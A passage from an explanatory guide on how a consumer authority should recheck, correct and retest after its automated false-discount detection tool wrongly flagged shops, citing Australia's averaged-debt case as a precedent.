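Officers next recheck the other 71 confirmed flags, including those in closed cases. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 24 hours. They should not wait for complaints, because a shop that paid without protest may have been as innocent as the one that sent its product codes. The Australian department failed to recheck other cases in this way after the tribunal's rulings. If there are too many cases to recheck, a random sample can show how widespread the fault is, but it cannot clear a trader who was not in it. The authority may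 then have to withdraw every decision that relied on the faulty step, as Australia eventually did with its averaged debts.

The same fault may also have caused the tool to miss false discounts, so the recheck should include some unflagged products that the tool matched in the same way.

To repair the record, the authority should mark the flag as wrong, not just delete it. It should also keep the original captures in case the shop claims damages, and remove the shop from any list of suspected or repeat offenders. If it named the shop in a press release, it should publish the correction in the same places and link it to the original. It should return any fine with interest without making the shop sue. It also has to correct the label in the training data, or the next version of the classifier will be trained on the error.

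Before the tool goes back into use, the team should test the repair on the coat pages and then on a fresh random sample that includes small shops. A program can pass the coat test just because someone wrote an exception for those pages. The new sample should also include discounts known to be false, because a stricter matching rule may avoid accusing honest shops by failing to match many products, which could also cause it to miss false discounts.
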